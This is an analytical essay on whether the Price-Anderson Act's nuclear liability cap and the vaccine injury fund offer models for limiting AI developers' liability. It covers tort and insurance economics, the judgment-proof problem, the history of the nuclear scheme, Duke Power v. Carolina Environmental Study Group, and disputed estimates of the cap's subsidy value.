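# Liability caps and government indemnification as precedents for AI: the Price-Anderson Act and the vaccine injury program

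## Liability, insurance and the ways a state can limit a firm's losses

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 are U.S. laws that relieve an industry of part of the cost of the harm it may cause. Price-Anderson caps what the nuclear power industry must pay after a reactor accident. The vaccine act moved most vaccine injury claims out of the courts and into a compensation fund. Congress passed both to keep private companies in a business they might otherwise have avoided or left. People who work on AI governance now cite the two laws as models because the failure or misuse of an AI system might do more damage than its developer could pay for. For comparison, Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, and the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United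 States an estimated $16 trillion. Should the law limit what a firm owes if its activity could cause losses on that scale?

### Liability and insurance

Tort law determines when someone who has suffered harm can make another party pay for it. It has two basic rules. Under negligence, an injurer pays damages only if it took less care than the court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005), a survey of the economics of liability, describes negligence as the dominant rule. Courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

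Liability compensates victims, acting as a kind of insurance they never bought, and it deters accidents, because a firm that expects to pay for them has a reason to prevent them. In the simplest version of Shavell's model, a firm that can pay for all the harm it might cause takes the right amount of care under either negligence or strict liability. The two rules differ in how they affect the amount of the dangerous activity the firm does. A firm that meets the negligence standard owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to do less of the activity. Strict liability gives it a reason by making it pay for those accidents too.

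Negligence also requires more of the court, which has to work out what precautions would have been worth their cost. This is hard when a technology's own makers are unsure how to build it safely. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, said the main advantage of liability over detailed safety rules is that the government need not know which steps make a system safe, because the companies have to find out. A negligence rule loses some of that advantage because the court has to judge which steps a company should have taken.

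Firms usually buy liability insurance against lawsuits. The firm pays a premium each year, and the insurer pays damages up to a limit. The insurer in turn passes part of its largest risks to other companies by buying reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites an estimate that liability insurers make 90 percent of all payments to tort victims. Insurance weakens deterrence, since people take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. Economists call this moral hazard, and insurers try to reduce it with deductibles, inspections and premiums that depend on how the customer behaves.

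Commercial insurance covers far less than the damage from a disaster like Hurricane Katrina. The largest single policies that Trout, of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, could find were in the low billions of dollars, for airlines and nuclear operators. A company that combines several policies might reach $20 billion at most. Weil's figure was lower, about $10 billion. The surplus behind all property and casualty insurance in the United States is around $1.1 trillion, and it already has to cover the country's cars, houses and factories.

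### The judgment-proof problem

A party is judgment-proof when it cannot pay all the damages it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) analyzes how this changes behavior. Someone with $30,000 treats an accident that does $100,000 of damage like one that does $30,000, because they would pay $30,000 either way. The paper also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it should not, and may then spend too little on safety.

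A formula makes this precise. It comes from Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, with a legal cap added here as one more upper limit. Under strict liability, a firm that cares only about its expected costs picks its yearly spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × min(loss, cap, assets)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident in a year, which falls as x rises, and "min" means the smallest of the three amounts. Society's expected cost is x + p(x) × loss, which is lowest when one more dollar of care reduces the expected loss by one dollar, or −p′(x) × loss = 1. The firm counts only the smallest of the three amounts, so it spends less on care than is best for society when that amount is below the full loss.

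Suppose a safety measure costs $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. It saves society an expected $500 million a year (0.5 percent of $100 billion), so it is worth buying. A firm whose liability is capped at $20 billion would save only $100 million a year and would decline to buy it. Removing the cap would not change that decision if the firm had only $20 billion in assets, because it still could not lose more than that. The measure pays for itself only if the firm stands to lose at least $60 billion.

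The choice of liability rule moves that threshold. Shavell showed that when a firm's assets are low, negligence gives it a stronger incentive to take care than strict liability does, because a firm that takes proper care owes nothing. If a court would count the $300 million measure as part of proper care, adopting it would remove the firm's 1 percent chance of having to pay. The measure is then worth buying once the firm has $30 billion at stake, half the earlier figure. The firm with $20 billion would still decline.

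However, care costs a firm near its limit slightly less than it appears to, because victims can no longer collect the money spent on it. Shavell notes that this effect shrinks as the probability of harm falls. In the example, it is worth about $1.5 million a year, which is negligible compared with $300 million.

The best evidence that real firms behave this way comes from oil, gas and industrial pollution. In 2001 Texas began to require drillers to buy insurance for damages beyond their own assets. Small drillers' violations of water protection rules then fell noticeably, while large drillers' violations barely changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). The formula predicts this pattern, since the large firms could already pay. Some of the improvement came from firms that produced less or quit. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019), the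 study behind these results, found that most of the lost production went to larger firms with better environmental records.

A change in the law can have the same effect as a shortage of assets. Of these findings, the closest to a test of a liability cap comes from *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021), which studied a Supreme Court decision that gave some parent companies stronger protection from their subsidiaries' cleanup costs. Toxic emissions by those subsidiaries rose 5 to 9 percent, apparently because they spent less on pollution control. The study found no sign that higher output was the cause.

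Firms can also keep fewer assets within reach of a claim. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) summarizes a study of hundreds of thousands of wells in four states. Five years after a sale, idle wells that had been sold were 5 percentage points less likely to be properly sealed than idle wells that had not, and wells owned by small firms were especially unlikely to be sealed properly. All of this evidence concerns fairly common harms, though. Sealing a well typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, and nobody has comparable data on how firms treat a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything.

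Trout doubts that the formula captures what drives frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It leaves out future profits, the privileges a company might lose in bankruptcy, and everything its leaders want besides money. Trout's gut feeling is that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash against an accident. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share and on founders' overconfidence. Friedman lists both the race and the judgment-proof problem as causes of weak safety spending. Trout's objection is a good reason to distrust any exact number from the formula, but it is much weaker evidence that a firm would take the same care if the law reduced what it could lose.

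The standard remedy is compulsory insurance. It has to be compulsory because judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy it. The person with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 judgment spends seven-tenths of the premium on damages he would never have paid. Suppose the law required the firm in the example to carry $100 billion of cover. A fair premium would be $1 billion a year without the safety measure and $500 million with it. The firm would buy the measure, because it would spend $300 million to save $500 million.

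This works only if the insurer can check that the measure is in place. If it can't, the premium is the same either way, and Shavell found that requiring insurance may then give the firm less reason to be careful than it had when its own assets were at risk. Insurers must also be willing to sell enough cover. If they will cover at most $20 billion on top of $20 billion of the firm's own assets, the measure saves the firm $200 million, and the firm still turns it down. Weil would get around this shortage by making developers pay before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked. Most other proposals for dealing with the shortage give the state a role.

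### Four ways for the state to step in

Writers on AI policy often conflate four instruments that differ in who pays. Suppose a firm with ample assets causes $100 billion of damage and would normally owe all of it, but the state wants to limit the firm's share to $20 billion.

| Instrument | What the state does | Who pays the $100 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Liability cap | Limits what the firm owes to $20 billion | The firm and its insurer pay $20 billion; victims bear the other $80 billion |
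| Indemnity | Promises to pay damages that the firm owes above $20 billion | The firm and its insurer pay $20 billion; taxpayers pay $80 billion |
| Government reinsurance | Insures the firm's insurer for losses above $20 billion | The insurer pays victims in full and recovers $80 billion from the state, which may have collected premiums for it |
| No-fault fund | Pays injured people without proof that anyone was careless, usually in place of a lawsuit | Whoever finances the fund: the industry, its customers or taxpayers. Victims bear whatever the fund's rules leave out |

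The cap and the indemnity give the firm the same incentives. It can lose at most $20 billion under either, so it turns down the $300 million safety measure in both cases. They differ for victims, because the government pays for damage above $20 billion under the indemnity, while victims bear that loss themselves under the cap.

Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), defends a cap by arguing that bankruptcy limits liability anyway. It argues that a legal limit well above what firms can pay, combined with compulsory insurance, would be better than relying on bankruptcy, and that premiums would be prohibitive without a limit. This defense fails for a company that could pay more than the cap, and Trout puts the net assets of Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon in the hundreds of billions of dollars each.

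With reinsurance, the firm's incentive to adopt the measure depends on how the state prices its cover. If the state charges a premium for its $80 billion share and lowers it when the firm adopts the measure, the firm again saves the full $500 million and adopts it. If the premium is flat or there is none, the firm saves only $100 million. A state can charge for an indemnity in the same way, and it can attach conditions to either reinsurance or an indemnity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan for insuring AI, suggests security requirements and transparency mandates. Incentives also depend on pricing in a no-fault fund. An equal levy on every producer makes the product more expensive and so reduces the amount of the activity, but a producer saves nothing by taking more care than its rivals.

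Two sources describe the Price-Anderson Act differently. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* describes a cap on plant owners' liability. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes three layers of payment, with insurers paying first, the industry second and the government third. This is a government backstop, meaning any arrangement in which the state bears losses above what private parties cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the private money at more than $16 billion, while the layers in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* add up to about $13.5 billion. More important, the two sources disagree on whether taxpayers or victims bear losses beyond the private money. Some nuclear agreements are clear about who pays. Under the Paris Convention, as *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes it, at least €700 million comes from private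 insurance, at least €500 million from national insurance and at least €300 million from cover that several states provide jointly.

Under the vaccine act, injured people can claim compensation from a no-fault fund financed by a tax on each dose. The act also restricts lawsuits against manufacturers, which limits what they owe.

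## How the Price-Anderson Act pays for a nuclear accident

If a large U.S. reactor had a serious accident today, insurers and reactor owners would pay up to about $16.3 billion in damages. Congress has committed to act on losses beyond that sum but has set aside no money for them. Under the original 1957 scheme, by contrast, the federal government would have covered 89 percent of the available money and private insurers the rest.

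### Why Congress acted in 1957

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology, but private companies had built and run its plants since the Second World War. The companies could not buy insurance against a nuclear accident, so the government often agreed in their contracts to cover their losses from one. Brown (2021), a lawyer writing for a group of energy contractors, traces the Price-Anderson Act back to those wartime promises in *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under a federal license, but it did not settle who would pay for an accident.

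At hearings in 1956 and 1957, utilities and component makers told Congress that they would not take part in nuclear power unless the law limited their liability. Industry and the Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, both thought a major accident extremely unlikely, but neither could rule one out. Insurers offered about $60 million of liability cover. The U.S. Supreme Court reviewed this history in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the case that decided whether the Price-Anderson Act was constitutional.

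A 1957 government estimate put the toll of a catastrophic accident at 3,000 immediate deaths and $7 billion in property damage, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Price-Anderson Act (1957)*. The $60 million in available insurance did not reassure companies because it would have covered less than 1 percent of the property damage. Suppliers had as much reason to worry as utilities, since a firm that sold one component might earn little from a plant and still face claims for the whole accident.

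Both houses passed the bill that summer with little controversy, according to EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability*. The original text, *Public Law 85-256* (1957), required the operator of each large reactor to carry all the liability insurance that private insurers would sell, which was $60 million. The government would indemnify up to $500 million in damages above that, and total liability for an accident, across all parties, was capped at $560 million. Victims would bear any damage beyond the cap, which in the $7 billion accident would have been 92 percent of the property damage.

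At this stage Congress offered victims nothing beyond the cap. The law's statement of purpose mentions funds only for "a portion of the damages." Congress did not base the $500 million on a calculation of likely losses. Representative Holifield told a hearing in 1974 that Congress had picked an arbitrary figure that seemed practical at the time and gave it a base to work from.

### From a federal indemnity to an industry pool

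In 1965, Congress extended the Act for ten years and provided that the federal indemnity would shrink by one dollar for every dollar of required private coverage above $60 million. As insurers offered more, the taxpayers' share fell and the total available to victims stayed at $560 million.

*Public Law 94-197* (1975) made the larger change by creating the industry pool. If an accident costs more than the reactor's own insurance will cover, the owners of all large reactors share the excess. Each owner's share is called a retrospective premium because it is due only after the accident. Congress set the premium at $2 million to $5 million per reactor, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over licensing from the Atomic Energy Commission, chose $5 million.

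By 1978 there were 63 licensed reactors, so the pool could raise $315 million. Insurance would cover another $140 million, and the government would cover the last $105 million up to the $560 million cap. Each new reactor reduced the federal share by $5 million. If insurance stayed at $140 million, the federal share would reach zero at 84 reactors, and each reactor after that would raise the cap. Congress had also restricted the indemnity to license holders whose required private cover was less than $560 million. The required cover for large reactors passed that figure, and the restriction is still in the law.

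The table compares the original scheme with the one in force in 1978 and the current one. The current figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

| | 1957 | 1978 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $60 million | $140 million | $500 million |
| Industry pool | None | $315 million | $15.8 billion |
| Federal indemnity | $500 million | $105 million | None |
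| Cap | $560 million | $560 million | $16.3 billion |

For the first two decades, then, the reforms helped taxpayers but did not raise the amount victims could collect. In 1988, Congress raised the maximum premium per reactor from $5 million to $63 million, tied it to inflation, and limited payments to $10 million a year. By Brown's figures, the cap for a power plant rose from about $715 million to about $7.3 billion. The 2005 renewal raised the premium to $95.8 million and the yearly limit to $15 million. The 2024 renewal, part of a large spending bill, extended the Act by 40 years to the end of 2065 without changing reactor owners' obligations.

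These expiry dates don't affect reactors that already have the Act's protection, which they keep for as long as they operate. Congress let the authority to cover new power plants lapse for more than two years in total between 2002 and 2005, and existing plants stayed covered throughout.

### The parts of the present scheme

Private insurance pays first. The Act's current text, in the U.S. Code title *The Public Health and Welfare*, requires the owner of any reactor of 100 megawatts or more to buy as much liability cover as insurers will sell at a reasonable cost and on reasonable terms. Since January 2024 that has meant $500 million per site, up from $450 million. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Position Statement #54*, which supports the Act, a group called American Nuclear Insurers writes all the policies, keeps about two-thirds of the risk and passes the rest to Nuclear Electric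 Insurers Limited and to reinsurers around the world.

Private insurance made up 11 percent of the total in 1957 and makes up 3 percent now. Victims cannot claim on their own policies, because ordinary property and liability insurance in the United States excludes nuclear accidents.

The industry pool provides nearly all the rest. It holds no money until there is an accident. Each owner then owes up to $158.0 million per reactor, plus a surcharge of up to 5 percent if claims and legal costs exceed the other layers, for a maximum of $165.9 million. There are 95 reactors in the pool. An owner pays at most $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the last installment of the maximum would arrive in the seventh year. The yearly limit protects the owners' finances but may make victims wait for compensation.

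The government has two supporting roles. If the yearly limit leaves too little money to pay valid claims, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must ask Congress for an advance or, where Congress has already approved it, borrow from the Treasury. The industry repays that money with interest out of later premiums. The Commission must also make sure an owner's premiums are paid when the owner cannot pay them, if necessary through a federal guarantee. It can then try to recover the money by claiming the plant and its revenues, and it can revoke the owner's license. Taxpayers would lose money if those assets were worth too little, but the loss would be limited to the premiums that owners fail to pay.

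Channeling protects suppliers. Most nuclear treaties do it by making the operator strictly liable and the only party that can be liable. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Price-Anderson Act Report to Congress* (2023) explains that the United States reaches a similar result while leaving state tort law in place, so a victim can still sue the company that made a faulty valve. But the operator's insurance and the pool pay on behalf of anyone who may be liable, so the valve maker pays nothing, and the cap covers it too.

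In a severe accident, victims do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Congress added this rule in 1966 because some states might not have applied strict liability to a reactor. The operator and the other covered parties agree in advance to waive their defenses, including arguments that they took proper care or that the victim was partly at fault. This interfered less with state law than a federal rule of strict liability would have. They also agree not to invoke short filing deadlines if the victim sues within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. The victim still has to prove that the accident caused the harm, which can be difficult with a cancer that appears decades later.

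The waiver takes effect only if the accident is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," a release of radiation severe enough to meet criteria the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has set in advance. The Commission has considered the question once, after Three Mile Island, and decided that the accident did not qualify, so the waiver has not yet helped any victim of a power plant accident.

All the lawsuits go to the federal court for the district where the accident happened, and a defendant can have a case moved there from a state court. If the judge finds that claims may exceed the cap, insurers and owners may pay no more than 15 percent of the cap without the court's approval. The court then adopts a plan for dividing the money, including a share for injuries that have not yet appeared. Without a plan, the people who sued first could use up the fund.

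For large reactors, the liability cap is the required insurance plus the maximum the pool can raise, not a dollar figure written into the U.S. Code. The cap therefore rises when insurers offer more coverage or when premiums increase with inflation, and it falls when reactors close. Each closure removes $165.9 million from the money available for the next accident.

### A $50 billion accident

Suppose one large reactor fails and does $50 billion of damage to the public. That is near the top of the range of $6.05 billion to $56.8 billion that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reported to Congress in 2021. The commission compiled these estimates of costs outside the plant from plant owners' license renewals.

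| Source of money | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance on the site | $0.50 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Retrospective premiums (95 × $158.0 million) | $15.01 billion | $15.51 billion |
| Surcharge (95 × $7.9 million) | $0.75 billion | $16.26 billion |
| No assigned payer | $33.74 billion | $50.00 billion |

About two-thirds of the damage remains unpaid. Estimates of the subsidy that the cap gives the industry start from this unpaid amount. Victims would receive somewhat less than $16.26 billion, because court-approved legal costs come out of the same money.

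Victims would also receive the money slowly. In the first year, the insurance and the first round of premiums would provide about $2.8 billion, and each later year would add about $2.3 billion until the pool ran out. An advance from Congress could speed up payment but would not increase the total, since the industry would repay it from the same premiums.

The owner of the failed reactor pays the same premium per reactor as every other owner. If it owns only that reactor, its share is $165.9 million, or a third of 1 percent of the damage. It also loses the plant, which the public liability layers do not cover. An owner of ten reactors elsewhere would pay ten times as much toward the same accident, despite having done nothing wrong. This gives owners a reason to care about one another's safety, whether or not they can do much to improve it.

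An accident could also involve several reactors, as at Fukushima, Japan, in 2011, when three reactors released radiation. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and the American Nuclear Society puts the figure for the whole accident at more than $200 billion. The Research Service calculates that the cap for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion, because each owner would owe three premiums per reactor. This assumes that each damaged reactor counts as a separate incident. If a court treated the disaster as one incident, the cap would stay at $16.3 billion.

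### What Congress owes above the cap

For large reactors, the Price-Anderson Act has no third layer in which the government pays, although *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the plan for insuring AI, describes one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to indemnify a license holder only if the private cover it requires is less than $560 million, and for a large reactor it requires about $15.5 billion. The confusion may come from the Congressional Research Service, which writes both that the Commission indemnifies reactor owners against damages above the cap and that any payment above the cap would need the approval of Congress. Only the second statement fits the statute. Even if the first were correct, it would mean little, because a reactor owner owes nothing above the cap.

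In 1975 Congress promised to review any accident whose damages exceeded the cap and to take whatever action it deemed necessary and appropriate to protect the public. In 1988 it made the goal more definite, "full and prompt compensation," and set out a procedure, which is in the U.S. Code.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission surveys the damage and reports to Congress. Once a court finds that claims may exceed the cap, the President has 90 days to send Congress an estimate of the unpaid damage, possible sources of money and at least one plan for paying all valid claims. A Senate committee then has 20 days to consider the plan before any supporter can move to take it from the committee, and floor debate is limited to ten hours. The plan fails unless the Senate passes a joint resolution approving it within 60 days of continuous session. The Senate can change these rules at any time, and they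 set no deadline for the House, which must also pass the resolution.

So victims can count on the $16.3 billion, less legal costs, and on a presidential plan for further compensation that Congress is supposed to consider quickly. The Act doesn't specify how much more they would receive or who would pay, though Congress kept the option of recovering the cost from reactor owners through a new tax. If Congress rejected every plan, the Act would provide nothing more. Victims might try suing the government for taking their property without compensation. In *Duke Power*, the Supreme Court noted that the Act left this route open but declined to say whether such a claim could succeed.

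Congress probably would pay something, since it has done so after other disasters. The Supreme Court cited the 1947 explosion of a fertilizer cargo at Texas City, after which Congress voted relief for the victims even though it had not promised any. But the relief act came in 1955, eight years after the explosion, so it is a poor example of prompt compensation.

The government still indemnifies university reactors and power reactors under 100 megawatts, up to a limit. Its largest indemnity covers contractors that run nuclear sites for the Department of Energy, including plants that made nuclear weapons. Their liability is capped at $16.6 billion per accident in the United States. The department pays the whole amount and has not required contractors to buy any insurance of their own. When Congress renewed the Act in 1988, it refused to exclude gross negligence or willful misconduct from this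 coverage, but it allowed the department to fine contractors for safety violations. Courts may not award punitive damages against anyone whose damages the government has to pay.

This is the part of the Act that has cost taxpayers money. Brown reports settlements of about $78 million over the Fernald plant in Ohio and about $325 million over Rocky Flats in Colorado. Each is more than insurers have paid for any accident at a U.S. power plant.

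### Three Mile Island

The most expensive of those accidents was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, on March 28, 1979. Insurers' representatives arrived the next day and opened a local office on March 31. The insurers covered living expenses for families who had left without an evacuation order. By April 2 they had advanced money to 2,400 people. They eventually paid about $1.2 million in evacuation claims to 3,170 people and more than $92,000 in lost wages to 636.

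The lawsuits took longer. A federal court combined them, and in 1981 the insurers agreed to pay $20 million for economic losses within 25 miles of the plant and $5 million for a public health fund. Payments continued into the 1990s. The total came to about $71 million, according to the Congressional Research Service. The American Nuclear Society divides it into $42 million for settlements and $28 million for expenses, so about 40 percent of the money went to expenses rather than to claimants.

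Three Mile Island is good evidence that the first layer works quickly for small claims, but it offers little evidence about the rest of the scheme. The total paid was about half of the $140 million in insurance that a large reactor carried at the time. Neither that accident nor any since has drawn on the industry pool. Nuclear insurers paid about $522 million from 1957 through 2018, including claims on policies that the Act did not require. Nobody knows whether 95 reactor owners would pay $158 million each without resisting, or what Congress would do after a $50 billion loss.

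### *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*

The Act's most serious legal challenge began in 1973, when an environmental group, a labor union and 40 people who lived near two planned Duke Power plants asked a federal court to strike down the cap. They won in 1977. The court found that the cap allowed property to be destroyed without compensation and irrationally placed the cost of accidents on a few citizens, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (1977). The Supreme Court reversed the decision a year later, in an opinion that six of the nine justices supported.

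The Court first held that the residents could sue over an accident that had not happened, because the plants would heat two nearby lakes, release small amounts of radiation, and probably not exist without the Act. A Duke vice president had testified that he would recommend going ahead even if the Act expired, but several suppliers had told him they would not sell to Duke without the Act's protection.

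The Court applied a lenient test to the cap itself, asking only whether Congress had acted arbitrarily or irrationally. Congress wanted private companies to develop nuclear power, and a limit on liability plainly served that aim. The justices accepted that any figure would be somewhat arbitrary, but they found $560 million acceptable because an accident causing more damage than that was extremely unlikely and Congress had committed itself to act if one occurred.

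On the likelihood of an accident, the Court cited the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The study put the yearly chance per reactor at 1 in 20,000 for an accident with nearly $100 million in property damage, and at around one in a billion for one with about $14 billion in damage and 3,300 early deaths. With 63 reactors, the first figure implies one such accident every 317 years. Three Mile Island, a somewhat less costly accident, happened the year after the ruling. A single accident is weak evidence against the estimate, but the Court itself had said the damage from a catastrophe was considerably uncertain and had referred readers to a critical review by the Environmental Protection Agency.

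The residents also argued that the Act took away their right to sue for full damages and gave them nothing comparable in return. The Court disagreed, mainly because it doubted that a utility or a component maker could pay a judgment anywhere near $560 million. Under ordinary law, the first people to win in court might collect everything, leaving the others with claims against a bankrupt company. The Act offered an assured fund, an orderly division of the money and, in a severe accident, payment without proof of fault. Trout makes the same argument about bankruptcy in defending a cap for AI. In both cases, the argument is weak if the defendants could have paid more than the scheme provides.

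The trial court had also found that the cap encouraged carelessness. The Supreme Court answered in a single paragraph that federal licensing remained as strict as before and that an accident could still bankrupt the utility that caused it. But a utility can't lose more than it owns, however large the damage (the judgment-proof problem), so for the worst accidents the Court was relying on licensing to keep reactors safe.

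## What the nuclear liability cap was worth and whether the industry needed it

A liability cap is worth money to a reactor owner even if no accident ever happens. The economist Benjamin Zycher once denied this, on the grounds that no accident had cost more than the cap. Anthony Heyes, another economist, replied in the magazine *Regulation* (2002) that he would gain from having the government pay for his car insurance whether or not he crashed. The subsidy is the expected yearly damage above the cap that the operator would otherwise have paid. For one kind of accident, that is

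p × (min(damage, means) − cap)

Here p is the chance of the accident in a year, and "means" is the most the liable companies could pay from their assets and insurance. The subsidy is zero if either the damage or the means are below the cap. The total subsidy is the sum over all possible accidents.

Most published estimates assume that the companies could have paid for all the damage. A $50 billion accident would exceed today's cap by $33.74 billion. On that assumption, the subsidy is $337,000 a year for each reactor if the yearly chance of the accident is 1 in 100,000, and $34,000 if it is 1 in a million. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), used the same two probabilities for the worst accident at a Canadian reactor, because expert estimates ranged from about 1 in a million to more than 1 in 100,000. The size of the damage is just as uncertain.

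| Damage | Yearly chance of 1 in a million | Yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $34,000 | $337,000 |
| $500 billion | $484,000 | $4.8 million |

The largest figure is 143 times the smallest, and experience can do little to narrow the range because the accidents would be so rare. With 95 reactors, the more likely accident would happen about once every 1,050 years and the less likely one about once every 10,500 years.

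### Estimates from premiums and from accident studies

Insurers have to put a price on the risk, so their premiums offer a partial way around this problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports that a site with one reactor paid about $1.1 million in 2025 for its $500 million of cover, or 0.22 cents per dollar. At that rate, covering the other $33.74 billion would cost $74 million a year. The real price per dollar should be much lower, because only a severe accident would reach the higher layers, but how much lower depends on how likely such accidents are.

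Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, estimated the subsidy from the liability cap by calculating the expected damage above it. They assumed that damage follows a log-logistic distribution, which has a long tail of rare, very large losses. They chose the curve that best fitted the premium for the first $160 million of cover and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They put the subsidy at $60 million per reactor-year under the old $560 million cap and $22 million after Congress raised the cap to about $7 billion in 1988.

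Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected a mistake in this calculation in a short comment. The insurance pays for the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large, but Dubin and Rothwell had treated it as covering only accidents that did less than $160 million of damage in total. Part of the premium therefore covers catastrophes, so the same premium implies less risk overall. The correction cut the estimates to $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

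Even the corrected figures are hard to reconcile with their inputs. The calculation put the chance of an accident causing more than $10 billion in damage at 8 in 10 million per reactor-year. At that rate, a $2.3 million subsidy would require each such accident to cause about $2 trillion in damage beyond the cap, unless accidents just below $10 billion were hundreds of times more common.

The Canadian results have the same problem. When the worst case is a C$10 billion accident, making that accident ten times more likely raises the subsidy by only 11 percent, from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million. An expected loss should rise much more than that. The fit apparently relies mostly on the premium and very little on the experts' probabilities. After overheads, the premium would pay for one full claim every 857 reactor-years. Multiplying that frequency by the worst-case damage gives a figure close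 to the expected damage that Heyes and Liston-Heyes report for most of their scenarios, although the experts thought such accidents were less than a hundredth as likely.

Heyes came to distrust the method because it assumes that insurers know the true odds of an accident and set premiums accordingly. He wrote in *Regulation* that they do not, and called the situation "symmetric ignorance." He did not think his own estimate was more accurate than the one it had corrected.

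The Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on costs, used accident studies instead. *Results and Implications of the Analysis*, a chapter of its 2008 study of nuclear power, took accident probabilities from a study of the Surry plant in Virginia and damage from a model of a radiation release near Philadelphia, counting $5 million for each death and $2.5 million for each injury. It concluded that a $500 billion accident would happen 3 times in 100 million years and that the subsidy was about $600,000 per reactor-year. But multiplying that cost by that frequency gives only $15,000. The accident would have to be 40 times as frequent to give $600,000, and the chapter does not explain the gap. It warns against reading the result as a precise estimate and adds that even a $6 million annual premium would raise the cost of a new plant's electricity by only 1 percent.

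Later work has not produced a better estimate. In *Nuclear Power: Still Not Viable without Subsidies* (2011), the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear subsidies, reviewed the estimates. The report cites a French estimate of at most €3.3 million per reactor-year, based on the chance that a reactor core melts and the containment fails. It adopts a range of 0.1 to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour, relying on Heyes for the upper end.

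That upper end probably contains a units error. Heyes wrote in *Regulation* that his analysis with Liston-Heyes implied a subsidy of perhaps 2 to 3 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90 percent of the time produces 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so $2.3 million a year comes to 0.03 cents per kilowatt-hour, about a hundredth of what he wrote. Dubin and Rothwell's uncorrected estimate was also still in circulation in 2011, when Global Issues' *The Nuclear Cost Shell Game* gave the subsidy as $33 million per plant per year, which matches their figure in 2001 dollars.

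The table uses the budget office's rule that $6 million a year adds 1 percent to the cost of electricity from a new plant. It does not adjust for inflation between the studies.

| Estimate | Main evidence | Subsidy per reactor-year | Share of electricity cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubin and Rothwell, after 1988 | Insurance premiums | $22 million | 3.7% |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, after 1988 | Premiums, with the policy read correctly | $2.3 million | 0.4% |
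| Congressional Budget Office | Government accident studies | $0.6 million | 0.1% |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | Earlier estimates | $8 million to $197 million | 1.3% to 33% |

Real accidents are not much help either. *Nuclear insurance subsidies cost from post-Fukushima accounting based on media sources* divides the reported cost of the 2011 disaster by the electricity the Fukushima plant produced in its lifetime. The result is the cost per unit of electricity for a plant that had a catastrophe, and most plants will never have one.

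*Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015), a statistical study of nuclear accidents worldwide, shows why more data might not settle what the cap was worth. In its fitted distribution, accidents ten times as large are less than ten times as rare. Each tenfold increase in size therefore adds more to the expected loss than the one before, and the expected loss is infinite unless accident size has a maximum. The estimate depends on what that maximum is assumed to be. If the largest possible accident is ten times as costly as Fukushima, the study puts the average worldwide loss at $5.5 billion a year, with a standard deviation of $55 billion. That is about $14 million a year for each of roughly 400 reactors, counting all damage and not only the part above a cap.

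My best reading of this evidence, if the estimates must yield one, would be wrong to state as a single number.

 A range from a few hundred thousand dollars to a few tens of millions per reactor-year is about as narrow as the studies allow.

### What the owners could have paid without a cap

All of these estimates assume that someone would have paid for the damage above the cap. Geoffrey Rothwell, who co-wrote the 1990 estimate, later questioned that assumption. Atomic Insights' *Quantifying the Price-Anderson "subsidy"*, a post on a pro-nuclear blog, quotes his 2002 conclusion that the Act had involved no direct subsidy. Like the Supreme Court in *Duke Power*, he argued that an owner without the Act's protection could pay only until it went bankrupt.

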